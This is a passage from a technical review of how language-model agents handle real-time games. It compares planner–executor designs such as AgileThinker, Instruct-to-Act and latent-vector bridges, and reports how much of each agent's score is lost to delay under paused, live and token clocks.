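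Whether a task repeats matters as much as its length. If the same game is played again, the strong model can first study the defeat and add the missing rule, so a gap in the program leads to only one loss. A robot in an unfamiliar house may not get a second attempt. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs saved or resettable situations, which are often unavailable in physical work.

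When a program is reused, the model calls and time spent writing it are also spread over more games. *Code to Control* (2026) reports programs for six Atari games that took 120 model calls in total and outscored PPO after 100,000 steps of training. A planner that starts a call every 4 seconds makes 120 calls in eight minutes of play. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), a coding agent gets up to two hours to write programs for a version of Overcooked, and those programs then play without further calls. Two hours is long for a single game, but over a thousand games it is at most about seven seconds per game.

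To get both, a designer could let the model write a new program whenever something unfamiliar appears. Lu and colleagues tried this with GameSense. The model built 12 modules where two had been enough, often a new one for each enemy, and the extra work forced them to pause the game frequently. It revised those modules 0.17 times on average, compared with three times for the fixed ones. Revision made the fixed modules good, raising the success rate against bosses from 10% to 60% over three rounds. A faster model would shorten the pauses, but its new code would still be untested when used in a fight.

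## The case for two models in parallel or a learned executor

An executor that could handle new situations without new code would avoid the risk of running untested code in a fight. Some researchers therefore replace the script with a second language model or a trained network and keep a slow model as the planner.

Advocates of two parallel models or a learned executor accept the argument for splitting the agent in two. They object that a script can carry out only the commands somebody wrote code for, so it can't use advice that doesn't fit one of them. A language model can act on a half-finished plan, and a trained network can learn to follow instructions in ordinary language.

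### A fast model that reads unfinished reasoning

Wen and colleagues built their Real-Time Reasoning Gym to compare ways of using slow and fast models together. It has three games, each lasting up to 100 steps:

- In Freeway, the player crosses eight lanes of traffic in as few steps as possible, and a collision sends it back to the start.
- In Snake, food appears and then vanishes after a fixed number of steps. The snake dies if it hits a wall, an obstacle or itself.
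- In Overcooked, the agent makes onion soup with a scripted partner that takes onions either to a pot or to a counter.

Each game has three difficulty levels, and the harder ones have longer crossings, more obstacles or a longer counter in the way. A step lasts 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 or 32,000 tokens on the token clock. Scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best result any agent achieved in that game.

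The *reactive agent* uses DeepSeek-V3, which answers without long reasoning and picks one action per step. The *planning agent* uses DeepSeek-R1, which reasons for as many steps as it needs and then produces a list of actions. AgileThinker runs both models at once. R1 reasons without interruption about the state it started from. Near the end of each step, V3 reads the latest state and whatever R1 has written so far, then picks an action. V3's prompt includes a warning that R1's guidance may be out of date and an instruction to treat it as a reference.

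Suppose that a step lasts 8,000 tokens, that V3 gets the last 2,000 of them, and that R1 needs 20,000 tokens to finish a plan:

| Step | What V3 can read from R1 | What the planning agent does on its own |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,000 tokens of reasoning | Default action |
| 2 | 14,000 tokens of reasoning | Default action |
| 3 | The finished plan, based on the board at step 1 | Starts the plan |

In one game of Snake, the reactive agent went for the nearest food and trapped itself three steps later. R1 was still reasoning about a board two steps old, but its output already included a warning that eating this food would lead to a collision. In AgileThinker, V3 used the warning to steer towards safer food.

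AgileThinker's scores fell less when the games became harder or faster. At 8,000 tokens per step, the reactive agent's average score fell from 0.89 on the easy setting to 0.15 on the hard one, while AgileThinker's fell from 0.88 to 0.50. At medium difficulty, shortening the step from 32,000 to 4,000 tokens cut the planning agent's score from 0.92 to 0.05 and AgileThinker's from 0.90 to 0.58. Each score is an average over the three games, with 32 runs per game.

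In some cases one model was enough, which the averages don't show. In Snake, the planning agent scored 0.96 to AgileThinker's 0.83 on the slowest clock, and the reactive agent scored 0.48 to AgileThinker's 0.42 on the fastest. Running both models is most useful when the designer doesn't know in advance how hard or how fast the game will be.

One way to use less computing power is to run only the reasoning model and cut it off when time runs out. Under a 4,000-token limit, R1 averaged 0.01 this way, against 0.39 for V3, because an interrupted chain of reasoning usually ended without an action. Splitting one model's worth of computing power between the two threads worked much better. AgileThinker's score fell from 0.84 to 0.72 in Freeway and from 0.92 to 0.85 in Overcooked, and rose slightly in Snake. It still beat both single-model agents in every game, so extra hardware explains little of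 its lead.

Wen and colleagues also had R1 write programs during play. In Freeway, the program can search every sequence of moves, and at 16,000 tokens per step it scored 0.96, slightly more than AgileThinker. In Snake, where one such program looked only five moves ahead, the programs never scored above 0.23. In Overcooked, they did not account enough for the partner. When every pot was full, a cook holding an onion stood still instead of putting it down and serving a finished soup. Successive programs also ranked jobs differently, so the cook could switch back and forth between two of them. R1 had no practice games, so these results are weak evidence about programs that a model has tested and revised before the game.

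### Six minutes per step

To check the token clock, the researchers repeated the comparison in real time, using DeepSeek's own servers:

| Agent | Freeway | Snake | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive agent | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Planning agent | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| AgileThinker | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.89 |

AgileThinker also led in all three games with the newer DeepSeek-V3.2. But each step in the table lasted six minutes, so a full game of 100 steps would take ten hours. V3, the fast model, did best in Snake and Overcooked with about 2,000 tokens per decision, which take roughly a minute and a half at the measured speed. That is slow for an action game. The experiment shows that a fast model benefits from a slow one's reasoning when both have plenty of time, but it didn't test games in which the fast model is also too slow. A faster model could replace V3, but it would have to read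 thousands of tokens of the slow model's reasoning and still answer in time.

The method also needs the planner's raw reasoning, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not provide. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the reactive thread could read only the finished answer. In Freeway at 4,000 tokens per step, this reduced version scored 0.26, compared with 0.05 for planning alone and 0.12 for reacting alone. At 16,000 tokens or more, it did no better than planning alone.

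These comparisons show that two models beat one, but none includes a hand-written executor such as DPT-Agent's state machine, so they don't show that a second model beats a script. A plain search program nearly solved Freeway, which hints that a script might beat a second model.

### Networks trained to follow instructions

A trained network answers far sooner than V3 and, unlike a script, can learn what an instruction means. Tang, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Planning and Control for Instructable Agents*, built such an executor for each of seven environments. (They are not the Tang and colleagues who made Realtime-Bench.) Their system, Instruct-to-Act, works as follows:

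1. A network with 800 million parameters, the *controller*, plays the game and learns a *world model*, which predicts what each action will lead to. It improves by practising inside those predictions.
2. GPT-4o looks at short stretches of the recorded play and writes, for each one, an instruction that would have produced it. This covers half of the recording.
3. The controller learns to repeat the recorded actions when it receives the matching instruction, and to signal when it has finished.
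4. During play, an ordinary vision-language model watches the game and sends instructions, such as to mine stone with a wooden pickaxe. The controller acts at every step. If it has no instruction, it plays for points on its own.

The table gives scores with GPT-4o as the planner. Each row uses its own scale, and higher is better throughout.

| Environment | Controller alone | GPT-4o choosing every action | GPT-4o instructing the controller |
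|---|---|---|---|
| Atari games | 809 | 670 | 891 |
| Crafter (2D survival) | 12.6 | 8.7 | 14.1 |
| DeepMind Lab (3D mazes) | 67 | 56 | 76 |
| Minecraft, finding a diamond | 8.2 | 10.4 | 11.7 |
| Overcooked | 170 | 180 | 193 |
| Pico Park (cooperative puzzles) | 31 | 50 | 70 |
| MindCraft (cooperative Minecraft) | 40 | 50 | 70 |

The combined system outperformed both the planner alone and the controller alone in all seven environments. Its largest gains over the controller alone came in Pico Park and MindCraft, where several agents have to agree on who does what. The planners coordinate by sending each other messages, which the controllers do not receive.

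The controllers were reliable. Human judges found that they followed 86% to 97% of 200 new instructions in each of three environments. Most failures came from vague orders such as "explore a bit more". Of 100 failures the researchers examined in Overcooked, 96 involved planners that had given two agents nearly the same job, and only three involved a controller that hadn't followed its instruction.

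Because the instructions are plain text, a developer can also change the planner without retraining anything. Four vision-language models worked with the same Minecraft controller and scored between 9.7 and 11.7. However, the controller has to be trained on meaningful instructions. One trained on random strings scored 8.3, about the same as one trained with no instructions.

Like the split agents with scripts, Instruct-to-Act doesn't stop to wait for the planner. In Minecraft it ran at 37.5 steps a second, against 13.4 when the controller waited for each instruction. However, about 51 steps passed between the controller's signal that it had finished and the arrival of the next instruction. Tang, Allen and colleagues write that this delay never affects low-level control, because the controller carries on with its previous instruction. That seems too generous, since a controller that keeps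 mining stone after it has enough is wasting time even if it moves smoothly.

Training took an average of 23 hours on four graphics cards for each environment. A single controller for all the environments did about 10% worse in Minecraft, so a learned executor is nearly as tied to its game as a script is. It doesn't need a fixed list of commands, but its practice instructions all describe things it had already done, so it has no examples of behaviour it never produced on its own.

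Some evidence from robotics favors a learned executor over code. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), a survey comparing robot learning with the brain, reports that GPT-6 Astra can control a robot arm by writing programs and leads the public robot policies with a success rate of about 22%. But each call takes tens of seconds, during which nothing corrects a slipping grip. Handing familiar movements to a trained policy roughly doubled the success rate in some cases.

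### A learned executor against a behaviour tree

Neither AgileThinker nor Instruct-to-Act faced a scripted opponent. Hösch, Sestini and colleagues (2026), at Electronic Arts and KTH in Stockholm, make that comparison in *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games*. They built a small shooter called King of the Hill, in which two teams of two fight over a zone and the first team to hold it for eight seconds wins. A team loses half its progress when one of its players dies.

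Twice a second, the language model Gemma 3 27B reads a summary of the game and outputs just two numbers, which assign each of its two agents one of four skills: navigate, combat, secure or retreat. Each skill is a small network that the researchers trained separately by reinforcement learning, and it chooses actions 12.5 times a second. The team's two rivals were a hand-written behaviour tree with the same four behaviours in a fixed order of priority, and a single network that had learned the entire game, an approach the researchers call "flat" reinforcement learning.

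Each pair of teams played 1,000 matches. The tree beat the flat network in 72% of their matches, and the language-model team beat the flat network in 67%. The tree won 51.5% of its matches against the language-model team and lost 46.4%, with the rest drawn. Hösch and colleagues call this result "statistically equivalent" because the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.103), but a non-significant difference doesn't show that the teams were equally good. The tree won 52.6% of the 979 matches that had a winner, with a 95% interval of about 49% to 56%, so the best guess is that it was slightly better.

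The result reversed against human players. Fifteen volunteers played against all three teams, and the language-model team won 23 of its 90 matches, while the tree won 12 and the flat network won one. Nine volunteers chose the language-model team as the most human-like opponent, and one chose the tree. Several noticed that the tree's agents always ran for a health pack at the same point or stood still on the objective. A fixed rule that works against other programs is easy for a person to learn and exploit. Even so, the language-model team's average rating for human-likeness was 2.8 out of 5, below the neutral mark.

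The study doesn't show whether the planner or the learned skills made the difference. The tree has rule-based controls, and its agents hit with 96% of their shots while the language-model team hit with 32%, so the teams apparently differed in how they moved and aimed as well as in how they chose actions. A tree that picked among the trained skills would have separated the two effects.

The paper's claim to avoid "manual rule engineering" is also doubtful. Gemma's prompt contains rules to retreat only at critical health and outside the zone, and to have one agent guard while the other holds the zone. These are much the same as the tree's rules, written in English. Each skill also needed its own hand-set rewards and training scene.

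Switching between learned skills can cause problems when each network has been trained on one job in isolation. A change from "combat" to "secure" could leave the "secure" network in a position that was absent from its training. Hösch and colleagues suggest this as one reason their team didn't beat the tree. Other possible reasons are that Gemma sometimes switched too early and had no information about how well each skill worked.

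### Words or numbers between planner and executor

Gemma's two numbers say which skill to use but not which enemy to shoot. A learned executor could accept far more detail than that, and robot builders disagree about the form it should take. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* compares three:

- Text is the easiest to read and correct, but it says little about the position of a hand and nothing about contact or timing.
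- A picture of the desired scene shows where everything should end up, though not how hard to push.
- A *latent* vector, a list of numbers taken from inside the planner's network, carries the most. Nobody can read it, and the planner and executor have to train together.

Some planners send the executor text, and others send a latent vector. *Physical AI* (2026), another survey, describes Hi Robot, in which a vision-language model breaks a task into written steps and passes them to a learned policy. A monitor can check a written step or a route before the robot carries it out, but not a latent vector.

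*Physical AI* gives an example of each advantage. In RT-H, the planner writes short descriptions such as "move arm forward", so a person can correct the robot in words and the robot can learn from the correction. HiRT uses latent vectors to let a slow vision-language model guide a fast policy. It raised success on tasks with moving objects from 48% to 75% and left success on static tasks about the same. The two halves can sometimes be trained separately, as in *LeVERB* (2025), a controller for humanoid robots whose planner and executor share a latent "vocabulary" of whole-body movements. A new planner would still have to learn that vocabulary, whereas any language model can already write an instruction.

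### The Latent Bridge

*The Latent Bridge* (Li and Shi, 2026) compares text with latent vectors using the same pair of models. The slow model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, receives the positions of objects in an Atari game and produces a few sentences of advice about once a second. The fast model, MiniCPM-o 4.5, takes the screen as input and picks an action 15 times a second, so it uses each piece of advice for about 15 ticks.

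In the text version, the advice goes at the end of the fast model's prompt. The latent version skips the words:

1. It takes the slow model's internal values at the last eight token positions, from a layer two-thirds of the way through the network.
2. A small network, the bridge, converts them into eight vectors of the kind that the fast model normally uses for words.
3. These go in front of the fast model's input, which adds about 5 ms to a decision.

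Only the bridge is trained at this stage, to make the fast model choose the same actions it would choose after reading the text.

| Game | Fast model alone | With text | With latent vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 273 | 401 | 628 |
| Road Runner | 0 | 475 | 608 |
| River Raid | 994 | 639 | 566 |
| Seaquest | 57 | 143 | 125 |
| Q*bert | 65 | 185 | 146 |
| Enduro | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Space Invaders | 135 | 162 | 142 |

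Latent vectors clearly beat text in two games, but with 12 episodes per score, the differences in the other five could be due to chance. In River Raid, the fast model did best with no advice. The bridge didn't help in a driving simulator either, even on routes that required planned turns. Li and Shi find that latent advice helps in the games where written advice helps, with a correlation of 0.93 between the two gains. Part of that correlation follows from the method, since the bridge learns to imitate the text version. Their rule of trying text first, because it doesn't require training a bridge, and building one only if the text helps is still sensible.

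The two wins are less impressive than they look. The fast model scored zero in Road Runner because its preferred action was to do nothing. After Li and Shi retrained the part of the model that picks actions, so that it could tolerate extra text, the model scored 958 alone, 1,000 with text and 925 with latent vectors. In Ms. Pac-Man, replacing the eight trained vectors with zeros still gave 408, about the same as written advice, so some of the gain came from the extra positions in the input, whatever they held. The scored runs also used a slower set-up than the one behind the 5 ms figure, taking about 157 ms per decision, more than twice the length of a tick. The scores therefore reflect the quality of the choices more than performance in live play.

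Giving the fast model both kinds of advice lowered its scores in three of the seven games. Ms. Pac-Man fell from 628 to 319, River Raid from 639 to 452, and Road Runner from 608 to 25. The other four games showed no significant difference. Li and Shi attribute the drops to the action-picking part, which had trained with only one kind of advice at a time. If they are right, training with both might remove the conflict, but they didn't test this. Including the last two messages in the prompt instead of one also cut the Road Runner score from 608 to 8, because the older message described obstacles that were no longer there.

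Li and Shi also found that the words nearest to the vectors in the fast model's vocabulary were random fragments, so the advice can't be translated back into text. The vectors for one game changed by only 3% to 8% from one message to the next, which suggests that they mostly encode which game is running and very little about the current danger. *LatentLens* (2026), a study of models that exchange latent vectors, warns more generally that a vector can contain the relevant information in a form that the receiving model can't use.

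Latent vectors make faults harder to trace. If an executor misbehaves after a written command, a developer can read the command and see whether the planner or the executor went wrong. With latent vectors, the developer needs experiments like the one with zeros to find out whether the advice had any effect.

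## How much delay costs when the clock is not paused

Researchers can measure how much delay hurts an agent by running it on the same tasks with the clock paused and with the clock running. The drop in performance when the clock runs is due to delay. Any failures that remain with the clock paused come from something else, such as weak judgement, poor visual perception or clumsy control. This comparison tests the assumption, made by people who add an executor (a script, a trained network or a second model), that language models are held back by delay and wouldn't play just as badly with unlimited time.

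### Two models at four speeds

Pan and colleagues did this with GPT-6.1-sol, which takes about 19 seconds per answer, and Jev, which takes 0.52 seconds. They used the 60 test tasks in their RealtimeBench, ten for each type of game. Both models received the same text description of the game and the same list of legal moves. The score is the agent's furthest progress as a percentage of a fixed target, such as eating 85 pieces of food in Snake or flying through the gaps between 25 pipes in Bird.

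| Game | GPT-6.1-sol, paused | GPT-6.1-sol, live | Jev, paused | Jev, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mario | 48.2 | 6.2 | 29.3 | 21.8 |
| Snake | 42.7 | 0.1 | 39.7 | 15.0 |
| Tetris | 57.1 | 0.0 | 26.7 | 17.7 |
| Temple | 43.9 | 0.6 | 25.7 | 10.9 |
| River | 38.0 | 0.1 | 41.6 | 8.6 |
| Bird | 33.2 | 2.0 | 6.9 | 7.1 |
| Average | 43.9 | 1.5 | 28.3 | 13.5 |

With the games paused, GPT-6.1-sol beat Jev in five of the six types and led by 15.5 points on average. When the games kept running, GPT-6.1-sol's average fell by 42.3 points and Jev's by 14.8. GPT-6.1-sol therefore lost 27.5 more points to delay than Jev did, which was more than its lead in skill, so Jev won by 12 points. This is the accounting identity from Zheng and colleagues' work on programs, now with both halves measured.

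GPT-6.1-sol did so poorly at normal speed that faster games barely lowered its results. In live Snake it ate one piece of food per ten games, the same as four other models in the study, and doubling the speed of all six games lowered its average only from 1.51 to 1.47. Jev did better at normal speed, and its average fell to 10.9 at 1.5 times that speed and 6.6 at double speed.

Jev, though, finished about 72 points short of the target when the games waited for it, and delay took away another 15. This suggests that Jev would gain more from better decisions than from faster ones, but the comparison is rough because the targets don't represent perfect play and some points are harder to earn than others.

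Bird is the exception, since Jev scored about the same live as paused. The model picks one of eight complete flapping schedules, and the bird follows it until the next answer arrives. Pan and colleagues suggest that this protects Jev from moderate delays, though they didn't test this separately. The explanation is plausible because a schedule acts as a very small executor. But Jev cleared fewer than two of the 25 pipes even with the game paused, so its score could hardly fall. The schedules also failed to protect GPT-6.1-sol, which typically left the bird on one schedule for more than five seconds.

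### Fast models that still play badly

Pan and colleagues also ran 11 other models on the live clock. The table shows a selection.

| Model | Type | Mean latency | Live score |
|---|---|---|---|
| StartLux 27B | Decision model | 0.82 s | 16.62 |
| Clef 27B | Decision model | 0.65 s | 16.34 |
| Jev | Decision model | 0.52 s | 13.51 |
| StartLux 4B | Decision model | 0.28 s | 12.22 |
| Clef-flash 9B | Decision model | 0.31 s | 7.66 |
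| JevK5 4B | Decision model | 0.25 s | 7.42 |
| MiMo v2.6 Ultra Speed | Language model | 1.60 s | 5.95 |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | Language model | 7.72 s | 2.44 |
| Open-Jev-2B | Decision model | 0.41 s | 1.65 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | Language model | 18.97 s | 1.51 |

No model averaged more than 16.62. Every model that took more than a second did badly, but among the rest, the fastest were not the best. The larger StartLux and Clef models took two to three times as long as the smaller ones and scored higher.

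The extra latency seems to become too much in Snake, which moves every 667 ms. StartLux 27B had a median latency of 860 ms, so most of its answers missed the next tick, and it scored 2.35 to the 4B version's 21.53. But its score rose to 19.53 when Pan and colleagues gave it the instructions they had developed for Jev, although nothing had made the model faster. It had apparently been playing worse than its latency required, and with those instructions it could allow for some of the delay.

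### Counting tokens instead of seconds

Pan and colleagues tested models that read text, and the slowest was extremely slow. Tang and colleagues used screenshots and a more typical set of 12 models in their Realtime-Bench, which has 20 games and 30 web tasks, such as winning an auction under a price cap before the bidding closes.

On the live clock, the best model was GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort, which succeeded in 43% of its attempts and took four seconds to answer on average. Jev took less than half a second and averaged 12%. That average appears to count the 20 games as failures, because Jev's percentages work out to whole numbers of tasks only if it does. Jev can't read screenshots, so it attempted only the web tasks. On those alone, it would have averaged about 20%, still far below GPT-6 Astra's 52%.

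Six of the models also ran on a paused clock and on a token clock. At high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 70% of tasks with the clock paused, 30% on the token clock and 14% live. Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded on 70%, 34% and 24%. The next table covers all six models at low effort and includes faster and slower token clocks. The live figures are averages of three runs.

| Model | Paused | 128 tokens per second | 64 tokens per second | 32 tokens per second | Live |
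|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 62% | 56% | 44% | 30% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 60% | 58% | 54% | 56% | 27% |
| Kimi-K3 | 60% | 58% | 24% | 22% | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42% | 32% | 34% | 26% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 22% | 18% | 2% | 4% | 13% |
| GPT-Realtime-2 | 16% | 18% | 22% | 8% | 15% |

The last two are streaming models, which take in a continuous feed and answer quickly. They did badly even when the clock was paused, so judgement was their main limit.

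The other four models all did worse live than on the strictest token clock. Gemini 3.8 Flash lost at most 6 points on any token clock but 33 on the live one. Token counts evidently leave out much of what slows these models down in practice. The ranking also depends on the clock's token rate. Claude Opus 5 led Kimi-K3 by 20 points at 64 tokens per second but trailed it by 2 at 128.

Small differences in the table mean little, because one task is worth 2 percentage points and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live scored 6%, 16% and 18% in three identical live runs. For the four stronger models, the gap between paused and live scores is far larger than this variation.

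### Does more reasoning help?

On the paused clock, higher reasoning effort raised the success rate of all six models. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, went from 42% to 58%. On the token clock at 64 tokens per second, the extra reasoning raised Kimi-K3's success rate from 24% to 36% but lowered Claude Opus 5's from 44% to 30%.

Tang and colleagues describe the effect of higher reasoning effort on the live clock as mixed too, citing Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, whose success rate rose from 6% to 8% in the first run. Over three runs, however, its average fell from 13.3% to 10.7%. Nine models ran live at both effort settings. On the three-run averages, higher effort lowered the success rate of six by 3 to 7 points and raised that of the other three by about a point at most.

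For example, in Gomoku, a board game won by getting five in a row, Gemini 3.8 Flash missed a 10-second limit on its move. Its output mentioned the limit, but the model then kept rechecking its coordinates and answered after 12.5 seconds, having produced 1,501 tokens.

Extra thinking can help when it fits into the time available. *ROAR* uses a multiplayer shooter that runs either turn by turn or in real time, with a fixed step of 250 or 40 ms. It adds memory and several rounds of reasoning per decision to two models. These additions raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's latency from 3.2 to 5.9 seconds. They helped it a lot in turn-based play and very little at 250 ms, and made it worse at 40 ms. The small Qwen-3.5 9B, running on a local graphics card, still answered in about 0.2 seconds with the additions and still benefited from them in real time.

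### Failures that a faster answer would not fix

GPT-6 Astra, one of the models Tang and colleagues tested, sorted 2,326 failed live attempts by their main cause. It classed 41% as what the researchers call real-time failures, a category that includes more than delay. In 19% of all failures, the model being tested was still reasoning when the chance to act passed. In another 13%, it misjudged whether to act or wait, and in the remaining 9%, it missed a change on the screen or relied on an old view of it.

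A further 21% were unfinished attempts, some of them caused by slow servers. Delay therefore seems to have caused between 19% and 40% of the failures, depending on how many unfinished attempts are counted, if the model labelled the failures correctly. The three models with no adjustable reasoning, including Jev, almost never reasoned for too long. They misjudged whether to act in 26% of their failures, compared with 10% to 13% for the other models.

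For comparison, Tang and colleagues recruited 27 people to do the same tasks, with five attempting each one. People succeeded 72% of the time in the games, while the best model managed 32%. On the web tasks, people succeeded 7% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 52%. People acted every 0.87 seconds on average, and the models every 2.9 to 11.1 seconds. Quick reactions clearly matter in the games. On the web tasks, GPT-6 Astra did much better than people despite acting more slowly, even though the participants could study the instructions for as long as they liked before starting. Averaging over both kinds of task hides how differently delay affects them.

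### Slow models that win anyway

Two studies offer evidence that a better model can make up for being slow. *OmniGameArena* (Lin, Qian and colleagues, 2026) includes 12 games built with a modern game engine. In its delay-charged test, the game pauses while the model thinks, then runs for the model's computation time, as reported by the server, before the action takes effect. This delay excludes network time.

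GPT-5.5 needed about 16 seconds per answer in this test, while the other models took 4 to 7. In MidlineClash, a race between two players to fill orders, it beat Claude Opus 4.6 by 10 games to 0 with the clock paused. When the clock kept running while the models answered, it won 5, lost 3 and drew 2. It still had the best average win rate of the four models tested.

That is a limited counterexample to the claim that the faster player wins, since five wins to three could easily be luck. The matches also became slow and nearly scoreless, with results such as 1–0 and 0–0, and the average score per player fell from 0.121 to 0.016. Lin and colleagues say delay narrows the margins because both sides face the same delay. The same rule applied to both, but GPT-5.5 was delayed at least twice as long. It won because it made better use of far fewer moves.

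GPT-5.5 did much worse with the delay when it played against the game itself. In MonsterShoot, where the player has to keep aiming at moving enemies, its score fell from 0.464 to 0.056, taking it from first to last among the four models. In SharedFloor, where two copies of a model fill orders together, its score fell from 0.368 to 0.048. In LastStand, where tiles fall away under the player, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both scored higher with the delay than without it, though five games per model is too few to be sure. Standing still on a safe tile is nearly the best strategy there, so a model that acts less often makes fewer fatal moves.

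In the competitive mode of *ROAR*, four characters fight to be the last one alive and earn points for kills and survival. Two weak models scored higher at 40 ms than in turn-based play, with Qwen-3.5 9B rising from 0.09 to 0.12 and Gemma-4 E4B from 0.07 to 0.11. *ROAR* suggests that this happened because stronger opponents played worse, not because the weak models made better real-time decisions. A control program that chose its moves at random supports this explanation, since it also rose from 0.09 to 0.12 and could not have made better decisions under time pressure. Without opponents whose play could worsen, both small models did worse in real time and scored zero at 40 ms.

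The strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, kept its lead in the fighting modes. It scored 0.54 at 40 ms in the competitive mode, although it took 3.2 seconds per answer, more than ten times as long as the small models. When four copies of it had to collect coins under fire from gun turrets, its score fell from 0.78 to 0.04, while a hand-written state machine scored 0.33 and 0.34 in the same mode. Delay therefore lowers scores far less when the opponents are slow too.

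### Idle hands and stale aim

When an agent is delayed, its action may arrive too late to suit the situation, and it does nothing useful while it waits. The clearest evidence for the combined effect comes from *ROAR*, which added a pause to each answer from a single model, Qwen-3.5 27B, without changing the model's thinking.

| Added delay | Average score | Ticks with a new action |
|---|---|---|
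| None | 0.33 | 74% |
| 0.25 s | 0.29 | 49% |
| 1 s | 0.18 | 20% |
| 3 s | 0.12 | 8% |

The character stood still on all other ticks, so a model with three extra seconds of delay was idle 92% of the time. Lin and colleagues tested whether delay led to worse actions or only fewer of them in SoloCraft, a game about collecting and delivering items. With the delay counted, GPT-5.5's score fell from 0.252 to 0.052, and it took 8 actions instead of 43. Its score per action rose slightly, from 0.0059 to 0.0065, so the whole loss came from taking fewer actions.

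An executor can make up for that kind of loss. *AutoPILOT* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests a version of this idea with GPT-6.1 Sol on 120 browser games. In each call, the model can press a key, send a fixed sequence of keys, or write a short program that watches the screen and keeps playing for up to two minutes. In one shooting game, the model lost three ships, then wrote a program that found the bullets by their colour and dodged them, and won within 90 seconds. The paper compares this approach with VISTA, which gets one action from each call, on its own games and on an existing set called GameWorld.

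| System | Games | Paused | Live | Cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VISTA | 120 new games | 56.1% | 38.3% | 17.8 points |
| AutoPILOT | 120 new games | 73.1% | 68.6% | 4.5 points |
| VISTA | GameWorld | 84.1% | 42.9% | 41.2 points |
| AutoPILOT | GameWorld | 82.9% | 80.0% | 2.9 points |

The same model, taking about six seconds per call, lost four to fourteen times as much when it could act only once per call. Much of the loss that other studies attribute to delay may therefore come from the agent having nothing to do between answers. High reasoning effort added only 4 to 7 points to VISTA, far too few to close the gap.

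The gap depends heavily on whether a game penalizes idle players. A third of the new games do, and in those VISTA fell from 56.7% to 16.7%. The overall figures imply that it lost only about 7 points in the rest. Similarly, in *ROAR*, Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 0.70 to 0.05 in the shooter under real-time play but still scored 0.55 in a cooking game.

Zhao and colleagues allowed 100 model calls per game, which limited VISTA to 100 actions while AutoPILOT could take up to 2,000. This helps explain AutoPILOT's lead on the paused clock, though it matters less when comparing each system with itself. A lost game also restarts, so an agent can lose a few times and learn from the defeats.

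Removing the delay does not help much if the agent can't see or steer well. In *LiveCraft*, Xie, Hong and colleagues (2026) had models play Minecraft with the world running or paused. The models used either screenshots, keyboard and mouse, or simple tools that report the surroundings and carry out steps such as mining a block. The table shows Claude Opus 5.5's average score out of 100 on eight survival tasks.

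| Controls | World running | World paused |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshots, keyboard and mouse | 30.3 | 38.4 |
| Simple tools | 51.2 | 81.0 |

Pausing the world raised the score by 8 points for the agent with a keyboard and by 30 for the one with tools. With screenshots and a keyboard, no model fully solved any of the eight tasks, even when the world was paused. The effects are hard to separate exactly, because the tools improve both sight and control, and Xie and colleagues ran each task only once per setting. Each task also had a limit of two real hours, so an agent that thought for a long time while the world was paused had less time to play. With screenshots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 21.0 when the world paused and 27.7 when it did not, although with pausing it died about once per task instead of 27 times.

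### What each clock leaves out

Pausing the clock shows the best an agent can do with its current observations and controls, not the best its judgement would allow with better ones. In Tang and colleagues' test, the model sees one frame per simulated second at every clock setting, so an enemy that changes direction between frames can catch the agent even if the model responds instantly. A fast model gains little from its speed because it has to wait for the next frame.

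Live results also depend on how fast the provider's servers are. When Tang and colleagues switched from live to token time at high effort, the streaming model GPT-Realtime-2 dropped from third to fifth of six models, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, also a streaming model, dropped from joint fourth to sixth. This suggests that both owed some of their live ranking to fast serving.

Like Wen and colleagues, *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) warns against comparing models by their token counts. It also argues that nobody can normalise physical delay away, and it recommends reporting how often an agent misses real deadlines on stated hardware. It also proposes a measure that doesn't depend on hardware, for controls that appear only briefly. If the agent gets *R* chances to act before the control vanishes and acts correctly on chance *r*, its slack is

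*S* = (*R* − *r* + 1) / *R*

An agent that clicks on the second of five chances has a slack of 4/5, and one that misses them all has zero.

The straight line that Wen and colleagues fitted to tokens and time (*R*² = 0.9986) also includes about 335 seconds that do not depend on tokens. If each data point is a game of 100 steps, that is more than three seconds per step. This delay hardly matters when a step lasts six minutes, as theirs did, but in Pan and colleagues' Snake it would last five moves.

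On every clock that counts thinking time, strong models that choose every action themselves lose much of the score they get when the clock is paused, and weak models score poorly however fast they are. The size of the loss, the ranking of models and the value of extra reasoning all change with the clock, so claims about them mean little unless they specify the clock and its settings.

### The test nobody has run

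Delay is the main limit on a strong model that picks every action in a game that penalizes inaction, while models that already answer within a second are limited mainly by judgement and control. It is less clear whether delay still matters much once an agent has an executor, because the studies with several clocks mostly leave the executor out. Pan and colleagues and Tang and colleagues had a model choose every move, and the state machine in *ROAR* had no planner. Zhao and colleagues came closest to testing this, but they had no token clock or hand-written executor.

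An experiment could show where the losses come from by running three agents on the same tasks: the planner choosing every action, the executor alone, and the two together. Each would run on a paused, a live and a token clock. If the combined agent scored nearly as well live as paused, the executor would be making up for the delay, and any remaining failures would come from the plan or the script. If its score fell a lot on the live clock but little on the token clock, the cause would be slow servers and input processing, which faster hardware could fix. A large drop on both would mean that the planner's commands go stale while it thinks, and that it should think less or issue commands that last longer.

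In such a test, the executor would need new observations at every tick, since one frame per second would waste its speed. The token clock should delay only the planner's commands while the executor keeps playing. This clock would add no delay for a script, because a script generates no tokens, so the test would also need the live clock to measure whether the script can keep up. Half of the games should penalize idleness and half should not, and each half should be scored separately.

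## How much of the score the planner earns

When a planner and a scripted executor together beat a model that picks every action itself, most of the points may have come from the script, which might have scored them under any sensible plan. In the single-cook kitchen, DPT-Agent's state machine alone scored higher than any agent that used a language model.

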